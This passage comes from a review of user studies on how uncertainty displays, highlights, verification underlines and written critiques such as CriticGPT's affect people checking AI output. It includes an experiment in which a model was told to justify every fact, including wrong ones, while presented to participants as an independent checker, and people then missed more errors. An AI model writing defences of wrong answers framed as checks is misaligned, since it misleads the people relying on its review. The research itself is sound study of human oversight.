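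A quarter of the participants saw the plain answer. The others also saw one of three displays of uncertainty. One group saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score that the model had stated and the researchers had adjusted. The last group saw every word shaded red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned lower probabilities.

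| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 67% | 65% |
| Shading for each word | 73% | 65% |

Word shading significantly raised agreement with the AI, but no display significantly changed accuracy. With word shading, people accepted 89 percent of the right answers instead of 83 percent, and 57 percent of the wrong ones instead of 52 percent. Half of the answers were wrong, so the gain and the loss almost cancelled out.

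The scores for each step didn't change agreement, but people checked less. They clicked a link on 32 percent of questions, down from 56 percent, and searched the web on 25 percent, down from 34 percent. They were also less confident in their own final answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram replaced outside checking because people felt they could judge the answer from its parts.

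None of these uncertainty scores came from a trained error detector, and dark shading can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about facts. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't select answers for the quality of their scores, because they wanted to reproduce what current models provide. The three displays differed in appearance and in how the scores were calculated, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of smaller units. The rise in agreement is one result among about ten measures and needs to be replicated.

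In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers corrected short Python programs that OpenAI's Codex model had written. They worked without highlights, with highlights on the least probable tokens, or with highlights on the tokens that other programmers were most likely to edit. Highlighting the likely edits led to faster work and more targeted changes, but highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit over plain code.

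In one example, the program contains "1" where it needs "−1". The edit-based highlight marks the part of the line with the mistake, while the probability-based highlight marks the function's name, which isn't necessarily wrong but which the model could have chosen in many ways.

The edit-based highlights were close to a best case because they used information that no detector would have about new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues had six programmers correct each program beforehand, then scored each token by the share of the six who had changed it. Sarti and colleagues built their human-made highlights in much the same way but found little benefit. One likely reason for the difference is that a program with a wrong number fails its tests, so programmers tend to change the same tokens, while translators can reasonably disagree about which phrases need changing.

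### What people like and what helps them

People's ratings of highlighting designs are a poor substitute for measuring how many errors people find with them. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), 208 IBM employees saw a question, a source text and an answer with errors in it. They rated the plain answer and six ways of marking it. Three designs scored whole phrases and three scored single words. In each group of three, one design coloured all the text on a scale from red to green, one coloured only the text with low scores, and one printed the scores as numbers.

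The employees liked coloured phrases best. In the second of two experiments, this design had an average rank of 2.6 out of seven, compared with 5.1 for the plain answer. It also raised trust in the AI system from 2.6 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 2.8 to 3.7 in the second. Printing a number on every word was the least popular design in the second experiment, and people thought it made the answer harder to check than leaving it unmarked.

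Employees in the first experiment rated the answer with coloured phrases as easier to check than the plain answer (4.7 against 4.3), but there was no significant difference in the second. Nobody in either experiment had to find an error, so the ratings don't show that the colours helped. The employees always saw the plain answer first, which may also have affected the comparison. The scores were nearly ideal, since the researchers either wrote them by hand or calculated them by comparing the answer with a correct version.

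The higher trust is hard to interpret. Do and colleagues found that people who had thought the plain answer inaccurate trusted the system more after seeing the colours, while those who had thought it accurate trusted it less. They suggest that the colours may bring trust closer to the right level. But the same pattern would appear if the first ratings varied a lot by chance, because very high and very low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate again.

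In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 film-makers, journalists and other creative professionals developed stories about climate change with an AI assistant that quoted research documents. In one of two sessions, software compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green, yellow or red. The software scored the quotations by matching text rather than by using a trained detector.

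People hovered over citations and quotations 21.4 times per session, up from 3.5, mostly because the new underlines let them hover over quotations, which they couldn't do in the other session. They hovered over each yellow or red underline 3.2 times on average, compared with 0.9 times for green, which is better evidence that the colours directed attention. But they opened source documents only slightly more often, 2.6 times instead of 1.8, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Trust rose significantly, from 4.6 to 5.1 out of seven.

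The warnings were usually right. Xu and colleagues checked all 84 quotations with a yellow or red underline and found that 79 were invented, attributed to the wrong source or paraphrased. They didn't check the 1,256 quotations without an underline, so the number of missed errors is unknown. Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting*, a page of design guidance, advises developers to test such displays with their system's actual users, because measures against over-reliance can backfire.

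### Written critiques and explanations

A detector can also say in words what is wrong. OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early version of this for code. As McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe it, the critic quotes parts of a program and comments on the problem in each. They trained it in three main steps:

1. Contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. They also check that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
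2. The contractors rate several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug is.
3. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Longer critiques catch more bugs but also invent more. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

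reward model's score + k × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has a score of 2.0 and quotes two passages, another has a score of 1.4 and quotes six, and each quoted passage adds k to the score. With k at 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 2.0, so the first critique is chosen. Raising k to 0.2 changes the totals to 2.4 and 2.6, so the second is chosen instead. A developer who wants to miss fewer bugs can raise k, much as they would lower the threshold of a detector that returns scores.

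The human reviewers in the study had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers' shorter critiques and gaps in their knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred a model's critique to a person's 63 percent of the time.

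Other reviewers started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, so they seem to have helped mainly by removing false comments. Both test sets contained only programs with known bugs, so the study doesn't show how much time a reviewer would lose to invented bugs in correct code.

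In a later experiment, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a serious risk in written explanations. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from three popular science articles, such as where a study took place or what its results were. About 30 percent of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

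| Material for checking | Time per fact | Facts accepted | Wrong facts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 s | 72% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 s | 65% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 s | 87% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the reported acceptance and accuracy, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the facts were wrong. The missed errors barely show in overall accuracy, which was 86 percent with the article, 83 percent with the paragraphs and 81 percent with the explanation. These differences weren't statistically significant. By the same calculation, people with explanations accepted about 98 percent of the correct facts, which almost made up for the errors they missed. Accepting every fact would have given an accuracy of 70 percent.

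The paragraphs saved time without making people miss more errors, though they led people to reject more correct facts than the full article did (about 16 percent versus 9). People judged lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, most accurately with the full article.

This experiment is a harsh test of explanations. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify every extracted fact, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so people were reading a defence presented as a check. A critic trained to look for errors, like CriticGPT, might have the opposite effect. But the result fits the review by Blanchard and colleagues, which found that explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources tend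 to reduce reliance on wrong ones.

### Why are the effects so weak?

False alarms are one possible explanation. Several of the translators complained that highlighted words often weren't mistakes, and people who check many false alarms may stop paying attention. If this were the main problem, highlights based on correct labels should work well. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested this with ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. Human annotators had already labelled every claim in the biographies as true or false, and about 43 percent were false.

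Each of the 148 participants read four biographies. After each one, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the Wikipedia article to check.

| Treatment of the false content | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Shown without marks | 78% | 58% |
| Highlighted in orange | 66% | 37% |
| Left plain, with the true content highlighted | 78% | 60% |
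| Removed | 86% | 59% |
| Replaced with vaguer wording | 90% | 56% |

Anyone who rejected the statements highlighted in orange and accepted the rest would have been right almost every time. Yet people with these highlights did no better than people without them. They may even have done worse, scoring 66 percent compared with 78 percent, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. False alarms can't explain this, since there were almost none. People must have misunderstood the highlights or given them little weight.

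Hiding the false content led to significantly better judgements than highlighting it. But the comparison is biased towards hiding, because participants in the hiding groups never saw the false statements in the biography. The researchers also corrected the vaguer wording by hand. A real detector would remove some true statements and leave some false ones, causing the problems described in the previous section.

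Highlights can also be hard to use because they are in the wrong place or cover too much, as some of GPT-5-mini's did in Huang and Lane's tests. The study of programmers shows that well-placed highlights can help. But precise marks aren't always easier to use, since the IBM employees preferred coloured phrases to coloured words. The human-made highlights for translators also had little effect, even though they marked exactly the words that other professionals had changed. Better placement probably helps most when finding the error takes longer than fixing it.

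Another worry is that people treat text without a highlight as approved. The inserted translation errors allow a rough test of this, because the detector missed some of them. For the six errors that it marked in both languages, an average of 78 percent of editors fixed each error with highlights and 61 percent without them. For the three errors that it missed in both languages, the averages were 36 percent with highlights and 39 percent without. The highlights seem to have helped editors fix the marked errors and made little difference to the missed ones.

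The average for the three missed errors combines very different results, though. All six editors without highlights removed one invented addition, but only half of those with the detector's highlights did. For the other two errors, editors with highlights did slightly better. This is too little evidence to rule out false reassurance. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that word shading reassured people in the medical study, which would fit the higher agreement with wrong answers. Some translators, by contrast, ignored the highlights and checked every sentence once they noticed that the highlights had missed errors.

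Even a correct highlight is of limited use to someone who can't work out the right answer. One participant in the medical study reported checking carefully on the web and being very confident, but got only half of the questions right. Blanchard and colleagues report more promising results from giving people a description of where an AI system tends to fail. In tasks from three fields, these descriptions made people better at checking for errors and at deciding when to rely on the system.

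A highlight adds nothing if the reviewer would have found the error anyway. Sarti and colleagues therefore compared each type of highlight with the changes made by editors who hadn't seen them. Those editors changed 14 percent of the text that the detector would have highlighted in Italian and 28 percent in Dutch, compared with 6 and 16 percent for randomly placed highlights. So some of the detector's highlights marked text that editors would have changed anyway. Editors who did see the detector's highlights changed 28 percent of the highlighted text in Italian, twice as much as those who didn't, but 24 percent in Dutch, which was slightly less.

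Editors without highlights missed more than half of the inserted errors. Three were wrong acronyms that none of these editors corrected. A wrong acronym looks as natural as a right one, so an editor is unlikely to notice it without checking the original. With highlights, 25 to 58 percent of editors corrected each one. Part of this improvement may have come from reading more carefully near a highlight, because more than half of the editors with human-made highlights corrected an acronym that those highlights hadn't marked in either language.
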